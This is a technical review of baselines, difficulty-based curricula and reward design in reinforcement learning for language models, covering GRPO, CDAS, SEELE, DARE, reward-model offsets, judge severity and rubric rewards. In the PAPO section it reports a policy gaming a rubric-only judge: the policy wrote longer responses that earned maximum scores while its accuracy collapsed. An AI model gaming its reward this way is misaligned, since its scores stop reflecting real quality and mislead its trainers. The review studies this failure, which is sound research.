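In *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) measured gradient noise relative to the squared size of the true gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with a fixed learning rate.

| Baseline | Noise-to-signal ratio (×10⁴) |
|---|---|
| PPO's critic | 1.74 |
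| RLOO | 1.67 |
| ReMax, the reward of the policy's greedy response | 1.63 |
| GRPO | 1.43 |
| Weighted by squared gradient size | 1.34 |

The gradient-weighted baseline had a ratio 20% below RLOO's but only 6% below GRPO's. GRPO and RLOO use equivalent means, so the gap between them has another cause, possibly GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each method also trained its own policy, and some policies may have had noisier gradients. The gradient-weighted baseline scored highest on all four benchmarks, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. The largest lead, on the AMC 2023 competition, is one problem out of 40.

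### Effects beyond variance

Two baselines can produce equally noisy gradients and still lead to different policies. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with three actions that had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. One baseline was 0.5 above the variance-minimizing value and the other was 0.5 below it, so their gradients had the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but with the lower one the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the second-best.

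A low baseline gives even a mediocre action a positive advantage. The policy then chooses that action more often, which reinforces it again. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat what it has just tried, so it explores for longer. Chung and colleagues prove that the variance-minimizing baseline can lead to a worse final policy than a noisier one. The expected reward is often higher than the variance-minimizing baseline, because high-reward actions tend to have smaller gradients as training progresses. The pass rate may therefore be the better baseline for learning even where it doesn't minimize variance.

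The proof concerns natural policy gradient, which rescales updates according to how strongly they change the policy's probabilities. Experiments with the ordinary policy gradient showed a similar effect. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also studies the natural version and finds that its variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. Subtracting the expected reward still ensures convergence to the best policy, because it makes the updates less aggressive.

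Pass/fail rewards remove part of this danger. If the baseline lies between 0 and 1, a failure always has a negative advantage, so the policy cannot commit to a wrong answer by reinforcing it. Rasch predictions stay within this range. SPO's batch adjustment can push the effective baseline above 1 on easy prompts, and then even a pass has a negative advantage. Partial credit brings the problem back, because an answer worth 0.7 has a positive advantage against a baseline of 0.5 even if a better answer exists.

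A stored pass rate that lags behind an improving policy is too low, which should encourage the policy to commit early to whichever passing answers it happens to sample. Raising the ability estimate promptly would counter this tendency and reduce the noise.

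## Do difficulty estimates make better curricula?

A curriculum is a rule for choosing which prompts a policy trains on at each stage. The scheduler that applies the rule must choose prompts before any rollouts exist, so it depends more on a difficulty estimate than the baseline does. To raise the policy's ability, most schedulers select prompts with a pass rate near 0.5. Adaptive tests, which measure ability by selecting each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers, use the same target because the Fisher information of a Rasch item and the variance of a pass/fail reward are both p(1 − p), which is highest when the pass rate p is 0.5.

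### Where the 50% target comes from

There would be a strong case for training on prompts of medium difficulty if one ability governed every prompt. All gradients would then point in the same direction, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 would just need about 2.8 times as many rollouts as one with a pass rate of 0.5 to give an equally clear signal.

When a model can guess the right answer, maximizing Fisher information and maximizing reward variance require different target pass rates. On four-option questions with a guessing floor of 0.25, Fisher information peaks at a pass rate of about 0.68, while reward variance still peaks at 0.5.

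Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, derive the 50% target without an item response model. Let g be the gradient of one prompt's pass rate, and let F be the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the probabilities of responses. For a small step d, with a penalty β on moving away from the current policy, the gain is approximately

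g·d − (β/2) dᵀF d

The best step is F⁻¹g/β, which gives a gain of gᵀF⁻¹g/(2β). A single reward is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p). The Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, then implies that gᵀF⁻¹g is at most p(1 − p), so

gain ≤ p(1 − p) / (2β)

This is only an upper limit, so it rules out large gains on very easy and very hard prompts but does not guarantee them on medium ones. The derivation also assumes a separate ideal step for each prompt and ignores how that step affects other prompts.

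The target also depends on the objective. If training maximizes a function f(p) instead of the pass rate p itself, the limit is multiplied by f′(p)². The table shows the resulting limits in units of 1/(2β).

| Objective | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 51 | 11.1 | 4 |

On the arcsine scale, which corresponds to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the limit is the same for every pass rate. On the log-odds scale, it is lowest at a pass rate of 0.5. The argument therefore favours medium prompts only if every percentage point of pass rate is equally valuable.

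Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use a different measure, the KL divergence between the initial policy and the best policy under the penalty. They state that it is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at 0.5. The exact value is

log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β

At p = 0.5 the exact value is slightly below the stated bound, so the bound is an approximation for large β. The exact value peaks at a pass rate of 0.42 when β = 1 and at about 0.1 when β = 0.1. Under a weak penalty this measure favours hard prompts, because the policy must change more on them.

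Small groups provide a more practical reason to avoid extreme pass rates. *ThinkPrior* proves that when GRPO divides by the group's spread, every mixed group, meaning one with both passes and failures, has the same sum of squared advantages, however many rollouts pass. The expected sum is therefore proportional to the chance of a mixed group. With eight rollouts, that chance is 83% at a pass rate of 0.2 but only 34% at 0.05. By this measure, avoiding very easy and very hard prompts helps much more than hitting a pass rate of exactly 0.5.

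### Matching game levels to players

Tio, Ho and Varakantham (2023), in *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators*, applied ability matching to a game where players jump over spikes. Their system, PERM, uses an item response model for continuous scores. They trained it on 14,506 plays of random levels by a software agent. It estimates ability from the scores, and difficulty from the density of spikes and the unevenness of the terrain, which are both level settings. For a new player, PERM generates a level whose difficulty equals the player's estimated ability.

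The researchers then tested PERM on people. Participants played ten training levels, or none, and then had up to 15 attempts at an unseen level. They needed 5.8 attempts on average after PERM's levels, 7.2 after random levels and 8.2 without training.

The advantage over random levels is less certain than the p-value reported by Tio and colleagues (p < 0.01) suggests. If the 230 participants were split evenly between the three conditions, the published standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.1. PERM's levels were also consistently harder than the random ones, so participants could have gained from harder practice rather than from levels matched to their ability. Adding a group that trained on fixed hard levels would separate the two explanations.

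### Filtering prompts after sampling

The most direct way to find prompts of medium difficulty is to sample a group of rollouts for each prompt and keep only groups whose pass rate falls within a chosen range. Bae and colleagues did this with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, sampling 16 rollouts per prompt and replacing rejected prompts until each batch was full. The scores are average accuracies (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

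| Pass rates kept | Score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |
| Limited on one side only (six versions) | 23.8 to 25.9 |

Filtering out both the easiest and the hardest problems helped, and the width of the range mattered little once it was 0.2 to 0.8 or narrower. Keeping problems between 0.3 and 0.7 raised a 7B model's score from 39.6 to 41.8.

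The results of removing only one kind of group are harder to explain. Removing only the groups with no correct answer lowered the score to 24.9, and removing only those with no wrong answer lowered it to 24.2, but removing both raised it to 27.3. Neither kind of group carries any signal about correctness. Differences of one or two points may therefore be noise, especially since one of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems, so each problem changes its score by 3.3 points.

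Filtering also wastes the rollouts it rejects. With filtering to observed pass rates from 0.4 to 0.6, the policy exceeded plain GRPO's best validation reward in less than half the training steps, but filling each batch took many more rollouts. Much of this waste comes from sampling error. With 16 rollouts per group, this range rejects 45% of groups even when the true pass rate is exactly 0.5, while the range from 0.3 to 0.7 rejects only 8%.

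### CDAS: choosing prompts before sampling

A scheduler can avoid this waste by predicting pass rates from earlier results. Kong, Guo and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, do this with Competence–Difficulty Alignment Sampling (CDAS). It gives the policy a competence C and each prompt a difficulty D, and predicts a pass rate of σ(C − D). After each visit to a prompt, CDAS does the following:

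1. It subtracts the group's actual pass rate from the predicted one.
2. It sets D to the average of all such differences for that prompt so far.
3. It sets C to minus the average difficulty of all prompts.

Half of the next batch comes from the prompts just above the policy's competence and half from those just below it.

CDAS resembles a Rasch model, but its difficulties are not on a log-odds scale. A Rasch update adds each correction to the previous difficulty, whereas CDAS averages the corrections, so its difficulty D stays between −1 and 1. If the policy's competence C is 0, a prompt that the policy never solves settles at a difficulty of about 0.40 and a predicted pass rate of 0.40, while a prompt that it always solves settles at a predicted pass rate of 0.60. CDAS can therefore rank prompts by difficulty, but its predicted pass rates would make poor baselines.

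CDAS favours prompts whose difficulty matches the policy's competence, C, and the pass rate on these prompts is not always 50%. In the equilibrium that Kong and colleagues describe, it is 0.5 − C, so with C = 0.2, CDAS would favour prompts that the policy solves 30% of the time. In the main experiment the average reward nevertheless settled near 0.55, possibly because the averages still included failures from early in training.

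That experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems for 110 steps.

| Method | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | 44.1 |
| Harder problems later, using human labels | 44.4 |
| More weight on recently failed problems | 44.7 |
| Dynamic sampling, which discards uniform groups | 45.5 |
| CDAS | 45.9 |

The main benefit of CDAS was speed. It scored only 0.4 points higher than dynamic sampling, but its training steps took 57% less time. After 55 steps it had reached 44.5, slightly above the final score with random prompts. On a programming benchmark, CDAS scored 18.2% and dynamic sampling 18.3%, compared with 15.2% for random prompts.

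These conditions suited a running average because the batches were large enough for each problem to come up about 15 times. FADE led CDAS on a pool so large that each prompt came up less than once on average.

### SEELE: changing a prompt's difficulty

Instead of looking for a medium prompt, a trainer can make a hard one easier. SEELE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, adds the opening of a worked solution as a hint and uses an item response curve to decide how long the hint should be. It assumes that difficulty falls in proportion to h, the share of the solution revealed. The three-parameter model then becomes

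p(h) = c + (1 − c) σ(k(h + μ))

where k sets how quickly hints help, μ reflects the policy's ability relative to the problem, and c is the floor.

SEELE splits 32 rollouts per problem into four rounds of eight. In the first round, the hint contains almost the whole solution. After each round, SEELE fits the curve to the pass rates observed so far and picks the hint length with a predicted pass rate of 0.5. It stores the last hint length as the starting point for the next pass through the dataset. In training, the pass rates in the third and fourth rounds were close to 0.5.

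For Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 24.2 |
| Best fixed hint length | 31.7 |
| Random hint length | 32.1 |
| Length chosen with a straight line | 33.1 |
| Length chosen with the item response curve | 34.2 |

Most of SEELE's 10-point gain over GRPO comes from giving hints, whatever their length. Adjusting hint length to the problem adds about two points over random lengths, and about half of that comes from using the item response curve instead of a straight line. GRPO was also at a disadvantage because the training problems were ones that a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had failed to solve. The hints came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, and SEELE trains the policy, to a small degree, to imitate them.

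SEELE calculates advantages from the mean of all 32 rollouts, even though their hints differ. Suppose the first round uses a long hint and has a pass rate of 0.9, while the other three have 0.5. The group mean is 0.6, so a pass in the first round gets an advantage of 0.4, rather than the 0.1 it would get against that round's own mean. The fitted curve, which Li and colleagues use only to choose hints, predicts a pass rate for each hint length, so it could supply a separate baseline for each round.

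The group mean is not quite independent of the policy's responses across rounds, although some argue that it is and that it therefore remains a valid baseline. A pass in the first round tends to shorten later hints, which lowers later rewards and therefore the baseline for that first pass. Using a reward prediction fixed before each round as the baseline would avoid this.

### DARE: reweighting old rollouts

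Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, keep pass rates current without an ability parameter. DARE stores recent rollouts for each prompt and weights each one by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the policy that originally did:

w = π_now(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

estimated pass rate = Σ w r / Σ w

Suppose two of four stored responses passed. If the policy is now twice as likely to write each passing response and half as likely to write each failing one, the estimated pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. To compute this, the trainer only needs to run the current policy over the stored text, not sample new responses.

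The method has two weaknesses that a joint model would avoid. If every stored rollout failed, the estimate stays at zero even if the policy has improved a lot on other prompts. Also, the weight of a long response is a product of many token ratios, so one rollout can easily dominate the estimate. DARE limits each weight to between about 1/55 and 55. When the effective sample size falls below three rollouts, it uses a prediction from similar prompts instead, as it did for about 11% of prompts in one test.

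Zhou and colleagues used each estimator to select prompts with a predicted pass rate of 0.5, then measured how far the prompts' actual pass rates were from 0.5. The mean distance was 0.189 for DARE, 0.278 for the best earlier method and 0.372 for random selection. Selecting prompts with fresh rollouts from the current policy gave 0.169. These distances include sampling noise, which would average 0.137 even for prompts with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 if the researchers used eight rollouts per prompt. DARE thus came much closer to the best possible result than the earlier methods did.

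### Starting without any results

At the start of training, a scheduler that relies on the policy's own results has no data for ranking prompts. Another model's results could provide an initial ranking. In *ThinkPrior*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers each prompt 16 times before training. The scheduler combines the resulting pass rate, weighted as four observations, with the policy's own results.

ThinkPrior ranks prompts by their chance of producing a mixed group, averaged over the uncertainty in the pass rate. This favours prompts whose pass rates are known more precisely. With eight rollouts, a prompt about which nothing is known has an expected chance of 78%, the same as a prompt known to have a pass rate of 0.17. FADE's uncertainty bonus instead favours prompts whose pass rates are less certain.

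*MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also averages over uncertainty in the pass rate, and uses the same estimate to compute advantages. It replaces each GRPO advantage with its expected value over the groups of responses that the prompt might have produced. Its largest reported gain over the strongest competing selection method is 2.45 points of average accuracy for the same number of rollouts.

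ThinkPrior was tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 250 problems. Over 16 runs per method, the prior reduced uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by only 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5.

The benefit also faded as training went on. ThinkPrior gives old and new results equal weight, so a prompt can keep a high rank after the policy has mastered it. By the end of the 60-step runs, ThinkPrior had produced slightly more wasted rollouts in total than the version without a prior. ThinkPrior did keep its advantage with a larger pool of 1,200 prompts.

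An item response model can combine results from many models instead of relying on one. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to such results and used its difficulty estimates as starting values. Across all prompts, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 with measured pass rates, compared with 0.62 for estimates from the single model. Among the 76 prompts most likely to give mixed groups, the correlations were only 0.45 and 0.38. The two sets of estimates reduced early waste by similar amounts. The item response model was better at separating easy prompts from hard ones, but scheduling depends mainly on finding the useful prompts in between.

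Difficulty estimates from another model can also rank useful prompts too low. The 3B model had either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on 21 of those 76 prompts, so these prompts started near the bottom of the ranking. But the policy's own results corrected at least some of these errors, and training had reached 69 of the 76 by step 30.

The net saving in compute depends on reusing the measurements across runs. Combined with dynamic sampling, the prior saved about 875 policy rollouts per run but required 4,000 responses from the smaller model. If the compute per response is proportional to model size, the saved rollouts make up for those responses after about two runs.

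Bae and colleagues also found that another model's pass rates can be useful for selecting prompts. Before training, they selected prompts with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. The final score was 28.4 with pass rates from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 26.3 with the policy's own. Filtering with the same range during training gave 29.8, so fixed difficulty estimates did not fully replace current pass rates.

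Predicting a new prompt's difficulty from its text requires no attempts at that prompt. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* uses a graph to group prompts with similar text into clusters that share a pass rate, and later results can move a prompt to a different cluster.

Krsteski and Meyer tested how well text predicts the difficulty of agent tasks. Their inputs included a written reasoning trace for each task and measures of how uncertain five small language models were about its words. Within a benchmark, the predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the fitted Rasch difficulties when the training data included tasks from that benchmark, and 0.23 when it did not.

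A single rollout would often be more informative than a difficulty prediction based on the task's text. In the earlier example of a batch whose pass rates have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the result of one rollout per prompt has a correlation of about 0.61 with the true pass rate. By Krsteski and Meyer's estimates, predicting a task's difficulty takes about 40,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 for one attempt by an agent. Text predictions therefore do not yet replace rollouts, and are most useful for discarding unsuitable tasks from a large pool or for tasks where each attempt takes an unusual amount of compute.

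### Faster training without a clearly better policy

Better difficulty estimates do not reliably lead to a better final policy. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with several estimators, nearly all of which used the same rule for selecting medium-difficulty prompts.

| Source of difficulty estimates | Mean distance from 0.5 | Final accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random prompts) | 0.372 | 67.4 |
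| The policy's own judgement of the prompt | 0.369 | 69.8 |
| The policy's uncertainty about its tokens | 0.312 | 69.0 |
| Stored pass rates | 0.299 | 67.9 |
| Stored pass rates with gradual forgetting | 0.284 | 69.7 |
| Similar prompts | 0.278 | 69.4 |
| DARE's reweighted rollouts | 0.189 | 69.8 |

When the policy judged difficulty by reading the prompt, the problems it selected had pass rates barely closer to 0.5 than those of randomly selected problems. Its final accuracy still matched that of the policy trained with DARE's estimator, which predicted difficulty most accurately of those in the table. A test with 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so the differences in final accuracy could all be noise. Policies trained with more accurate estimators did tend to reach a given accuracy in fewer steps, which suggests that selection mainly affects training speed.

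Compared with random prompts, selecting medium prompts with DARE's estimator raised accuracy from 77.1% to 82.9% on level 3 problems and from 66.4% to 71.1% on level 4. On level 5, the hardest, accuracy fell from 45.5% to 43.3%. That drop is only about three problems, but there is no sign that practice on medium prompts helped with the hardest ones. This is a further concern because the Rasch argument for a 50% target assumes that progress on medium prompts raises an ability that all prompts share.

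Selection also changes what training maximizes. If a scheduler chooses prompts with pass rate p at a rate q(p), then q(p) weights each prompt's gradient, and by Davis and Recht's rule the objective becomes the integral of q. If q has a narrow peak at p = 0.5, the objective is close to the number of prompts that the policy solves more than half the time. Raising a pass rate from 0.02 to 0.12, or from 0.90 to 0.99, barely increases this objective.

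With DARE's published settings, a prompt's selection rate is proportional to (p(1 − p))⁵⁰, where p is its pass rate. This peaks very narrowly at 0.5. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.4 is 13% as likely to be chosen as one at 0.5, a prompt at 0.3 is 0.016% as likely, and a prompt at 0.2 is about one five-billionth as likely. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that DARE keeps easy and hard prompts in training.

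The discrepancy makes DARE's main result difficult to interpret. The full method gives hard prompts 16 rollouts instead of eight and adds hints from earlier successes. It reached 72.6% on MATH-500 and 53.6% on level 5, compared with 67.4% and 45.5% for GRPO. The extra help on hard prompts may not explain these gains, because the method counts a prompt as hard only when its pass rate is below 0.2, and the published rule would almost never select such a prompt. An experiment with a 7B model was meant to separate the effects of the components, but three of its four GRPO baseline scores match those of the 1.5B model, so it cannot show which component produced the gains.

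A better test would compare several target pass rates, using the same number of rollouts for each and repeating the runs, and report accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard problems. It should also exclude ambiguous prompts, because their pass rates can stay near 50% however much the policy improves, which makes the scheduler keep selecting them.

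## Does the approach carry over to preference and safety training?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers. For open-ended requests, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons of responses, or from a judge model that applies a rubric or a safety policy. A baseline still leaves the gradient unbiased, because the proof does not require rewards to be 0 or 1. However, the average reward on a prompt may no longer measure its difficulty, and a single ability parameter may no longer describe the policy.

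### Reward models have no common zero

To train a typical reward model, people compare two responses to the same prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that they prefer y⁺ to y⁻ as

σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r is the reward model's score. Adding a constant c(x) to every score on the prompt leaves the difference unchanged, so the new scores fit the comparisons equally well. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that even infinite data would not determine which version training produces.

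Suppose two responses to prompt A score 3 and 1, and two responses to prompt B score 0 and −2. A looks easier because its average is 2 and B's is −1. Subtracting 4 from A's scores lowers its average to −2, so A now looks harder. The better response to A wins with probability σ(2) = 0.88 in both versions, so a low average reward is not evidence that a prompt is hard. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the choice of constants added to each prompt's scores can make differences between prompts account for any share of the variance in rewards, from none to nearly all.

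Baselines differ in how much of this offset they remove.

| Baseline | Offset left in the advantage |
|---|---|
| Group mean or leave-one-out mean | None |
| Stored average for the same prompt | None, once the average has settled |
| Batch mean | c(x) minus the average offset |
| Shrinkage toward the batch mean with weight λ | λ times the same difference |

The leave-one-out advantage is an average of differences between rewards on the same prompt, so the constant cancels exactly. Subtracting a stored average also removes the constant, but the trainer may need to restart that average if it replaces the reward model.

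An offset left in the advantage makes the gradient noisier without biasing it. If rewards within a prompt have a variance of 1 and offsets have a variance of 2, a batch-mean baseline triples the mean squared advantage, even if all prompts are equally difficult.

A critic can learn the offsets from the prompt text, but this takes training. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by such offsets can produce different PPO updates when the critic starts from the same weights.

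Offsets may not matter much in practice. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts with a reward model fitted to about 700,000 comparisons. With a batch-mean baseline and one rollout per prompt, the policy scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark. GRPO and RLOO cancel offsets exactly but did not clearly do better, scoring 46.8 and 44.6 with four rollouts per prompt.

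For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend subtracting the group mean and then dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Subtracting the mean first also keeps the offsets out of the standard deviation.

### Pooling brings the offset back

Reward-model scores have no fixed range, so a simple joint model would predict θ − b directly, without the logistic curve. If the reward model adds an arbitrary offset c(x) to every score for prompt x, the fitted difficulty changes from b to b − c(x). The baseline for that prompt is still correct, since it has to include the offset. But the fitted difficulty no longer measures difficulty, and a scheduler that used it to find medium-difficulty prompts could select them largely by their offsets.

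Offsets also weaken the case for borrowing information from other prompts. Suppose rewards within a prompt have a variance of 1, and each prompt gets four rollouts. If the baseline for each rollout is the mean of the other three, its noise variance is 1/3. If the prompts' true averages have a variance of 0.5, the best shrinkage weight is 0.40, which cuts the baseline's squared error by 40%. Adding offsets that are unrelated to those averages and have a variance of 2 lowers the best weight to 0.12 and the error reduction to 12%. Keeping the weight at 0.40 would make the error 56% larger than with no shrinkage.

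Converting scores to the range from 0 to 1 with σ would make the problem worse. Raising a response's score from 0 to 1 raises the converted reward from 0.50 to 0.73. If an offset of 3 is added to both scores, the same improvement raises the reward only from 0.95 to 0.98. The offset then affects the reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so even subtracting the group mean no longer cancels it.

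One remedy is to centre the scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, so that several reward models can be combined. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also centres scores, so that arbitrary offsets don't look like real disagreement between reward models. Centring removes the arbitrary offsets, but it pulls the average score on a training prompt toward zero whether its responses were good or bad. The scores still don't measure the prompt's difficulty, because the comparisons contain no information about it.

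Absolute ratings do contain this information. *Poolwise* notes that a reward model trained to predict ratings cannot shift a prompt's scores freely, because its average prediction would then differ from the average rating.

Another option is to compare each rollout with a fixed reference answer. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) does this and trains the policy to maximize its probability of winning. The comparison cancels any prompt offset, and a win can count as a pass in a Rasch model. The fitted difficulty then depends on the reference's quality as well as on the prompt, so an easy request with an excellent reference can look hard.

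### Partial credit

A rubric may award 0, 0.5 or 1. The *graded-response model* handles such scores with a separate difficulty for reaching each level:

P(score of at least level k) = σ(a(θ − bₖ))

Suppose a = 1, and the difficulties are −1 for reaching a reward of 0.5 and 1 for reaching a reward of 1. At θ = 0, the policy reaches the two levels with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the expected reward, which is the baseline, is 0.50. At θ = 1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.50, and the baseline is 0.69.

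For scores on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, Balkır and colleagues keep the Rasch curve μ = σ(θ − b) as the average score and set the variance to

k μ(1 − μ)

A pass/fail reward has k = 1. With a smaller k, scores stay closer to the curve, so each gives more information about ability. Under the approximation that Balkır and colleagues use, one score with k = 0.1 is as informative as ten pass/fail results. The baseline is μ for any k, but k determines how far the trainer should move θ and b after each score. An alternative based on the Beta distribution needs adjustment to handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, which is inconvenient for rubrics.

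With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also turn trivial differences between scores into full-sized updates. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, the advantages are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both groups. With pass/fail rewards, a group of eight with both passes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, but graded rewards have no such minimum.

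### Judges of differing severity

The *many-facet Rasch model* adds a term s for the severity of the judge. As set out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the log-odds of receiving category k rather than the one below it are

θ − b − s − τₖ

where τₖ is the threshold between the two categories. With only a pass and a fail, and the threshold set to zero, the pass rate is σ(θ − b − s). If ability equals difficulty, a judge with s = 0 passes half the rollouts and a judge with s = 1 passes 27%.

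A judge's severity hardly affects advantages computed against a group mean if that judge scores the whole group. If a trainer assigns judges at random within a group, a lenient judge gives some rollouts undeserved positive advantages. This adds noise, which a separate baseline for each judge would reduce.

Judge models differ considerably in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese student essays and analyzed their severity with a many-facet model. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although each judge's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity changed between the older and newer model in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points.

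In training, replacing the judge with a harsher version would look like a sudden loss of ability. A trainer could distinguish a harsher judge from a real loss of ability by having both versions of the judge score the same stored responses. In Sunkavalli's data, calibration against a fixed set of essays reduced a false decline from 133 points to 0.1. Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes.

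Human raters also use scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 people to convert a reward model's scores into that person's ratings. When the offsets and slopes were shrunk toward the population average, the prediction error was 8.6% lower than with one conversion for everyone. The conversion does not change which response ranks highest for a person as long as their slope is positive, but it can still affect training by changing the size of the rewards.

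### Rubric criteria as test items

Item response models already have a direct use in rubric-based training, but they supply the reward and not the baseline. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as an item and each rollout as a test-taker. The probability that a rollout of quality z satisfies a criterion is

Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and the trainer updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the quality z that best explains which criteria the rollout satisfied, given a bell-curve prior centred on zero.

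Two rollouts that earn the same number of rubric points can therefore receive different rewards. In the Rasch model, which has a logistic curve and equal discriminations, the number of satisfied criteria alone would determine the order of rollouts. Yazdani and colleagues use the normal curve so that the difficulty of the satisfied criteria can also affect the order.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the trained policy satisfied 75.1% of criteria on average across four datasets, compared with 73.4% when the reward was the usual weighted sum of points. The difference was close to zero with two other models (−0.2 and +0.1 points). Each condition had only one training run, so the gain with Qwen3.5-4B may be partly due to chance.

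The reduction in judging is more convincing. Yazdani and colleagues also used Fisher information to choose which criteria to judge next. Judging half the criteria this way produced a policy that scored within 0.1 points of one trained using GRPO with full judging. On two datasets, it cut judge requests by 49% and the time per training step by 24% to 29%, compared with judging every criterion under the same item response model.

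Varying the discriminations improved the model's predictions little. The AUC for predicting a criterion's verdict from the verdicts on the others was 79.5% with fitted discriminations and 79.4% with equal ones. Quality also explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording.

GRPO still subtracts the group mean from these rewards. Each rubric has its own quality scale, and the prior pulls quality toward zero on every prompt, so the average quality on a prompt measures difficulty no more reliably than an average reward-model score does.

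### Outcome and rubric rewards in PAPO

Rubrics can also supplement a checkable answer. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to reward Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems. A judge model scored the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows peak accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, except for the rubric-only run, which shows accuracy at step 300.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Later in training |
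|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 46.3 | Fell to 43.0 |
| Rubric score | 44.0 | Collapsed to 2.4 |
| Product of the two | 46.7 | Stayed close to the outcome reward |
| PAPO | 51.3 | Still improving at the end |

When the rubric was the only reward, responses grew longer and the judge's scores rose to the maximum while accuracy collapsed. With the outcome reward, the share of rollouts with zero advantage grew from about 40% to 69% as more groups contained only correct responses.

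PAPO calculates two advantages and adds them. One compares the correctness of all rollouts in the group, as in GRPO. The other compares rubric scores among the correct rollouts only, so a wrong answer cannot gain from impressive-looking reasoning. An all-correct group can still produce an update. The zero-advantage share stayed at about 44%.

In tests with three seeds on five models, PAPO raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.1 to 5.3 points. Replacing the rubric scores with random ones gave worse results than GRPO, so the benefit does not come simply from having more nonzero advantages. On a sample of correct answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 94.6% of the time. Including wrong answers in the rubric comparison lowered accuracy on OlympiadBench from 51.3% to 49.6%.

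PAPO divides each part by its own standard deviation, which can penalize small faults heavily. If eight rollouts are correct but one of them has slightly flawed reasoning, with a rubric score of 0.5 instead of 1, that rollout's advantage is −2.65. GRPO gives the same penalty to the only wrong answer in a group of eight.

To replace PAPO's group means, an item response model would need to predict both the pass rate and the average rubric score among correct answers. One difficulty parameter per problem would not predict both, because an answer can be easy to find but hard to justify properly. PAPO also needs a checkable answer to identify the correct rollouts. Tan and colleagues have not tested it with preference rewards.

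### Is safety a single ability?

Progress on one mathematics problem could plausibly predict progress on another, but safety training can reward opposite behaviours. For example, a policy should refuse to help with an attack and still answer a harmless question that contains alarming words.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how many abilities such behaviour involves. They collected one response from each of up to 192 language models to each of 5,255 prompts in eight benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. For the 134 language models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations between these estimates. They also used the fitted item response models to look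 for aberrant response patterns.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Comparative fit index (0.95 is the usual minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | Poor fit by a separate measure |
| 2 | 69% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.97 |

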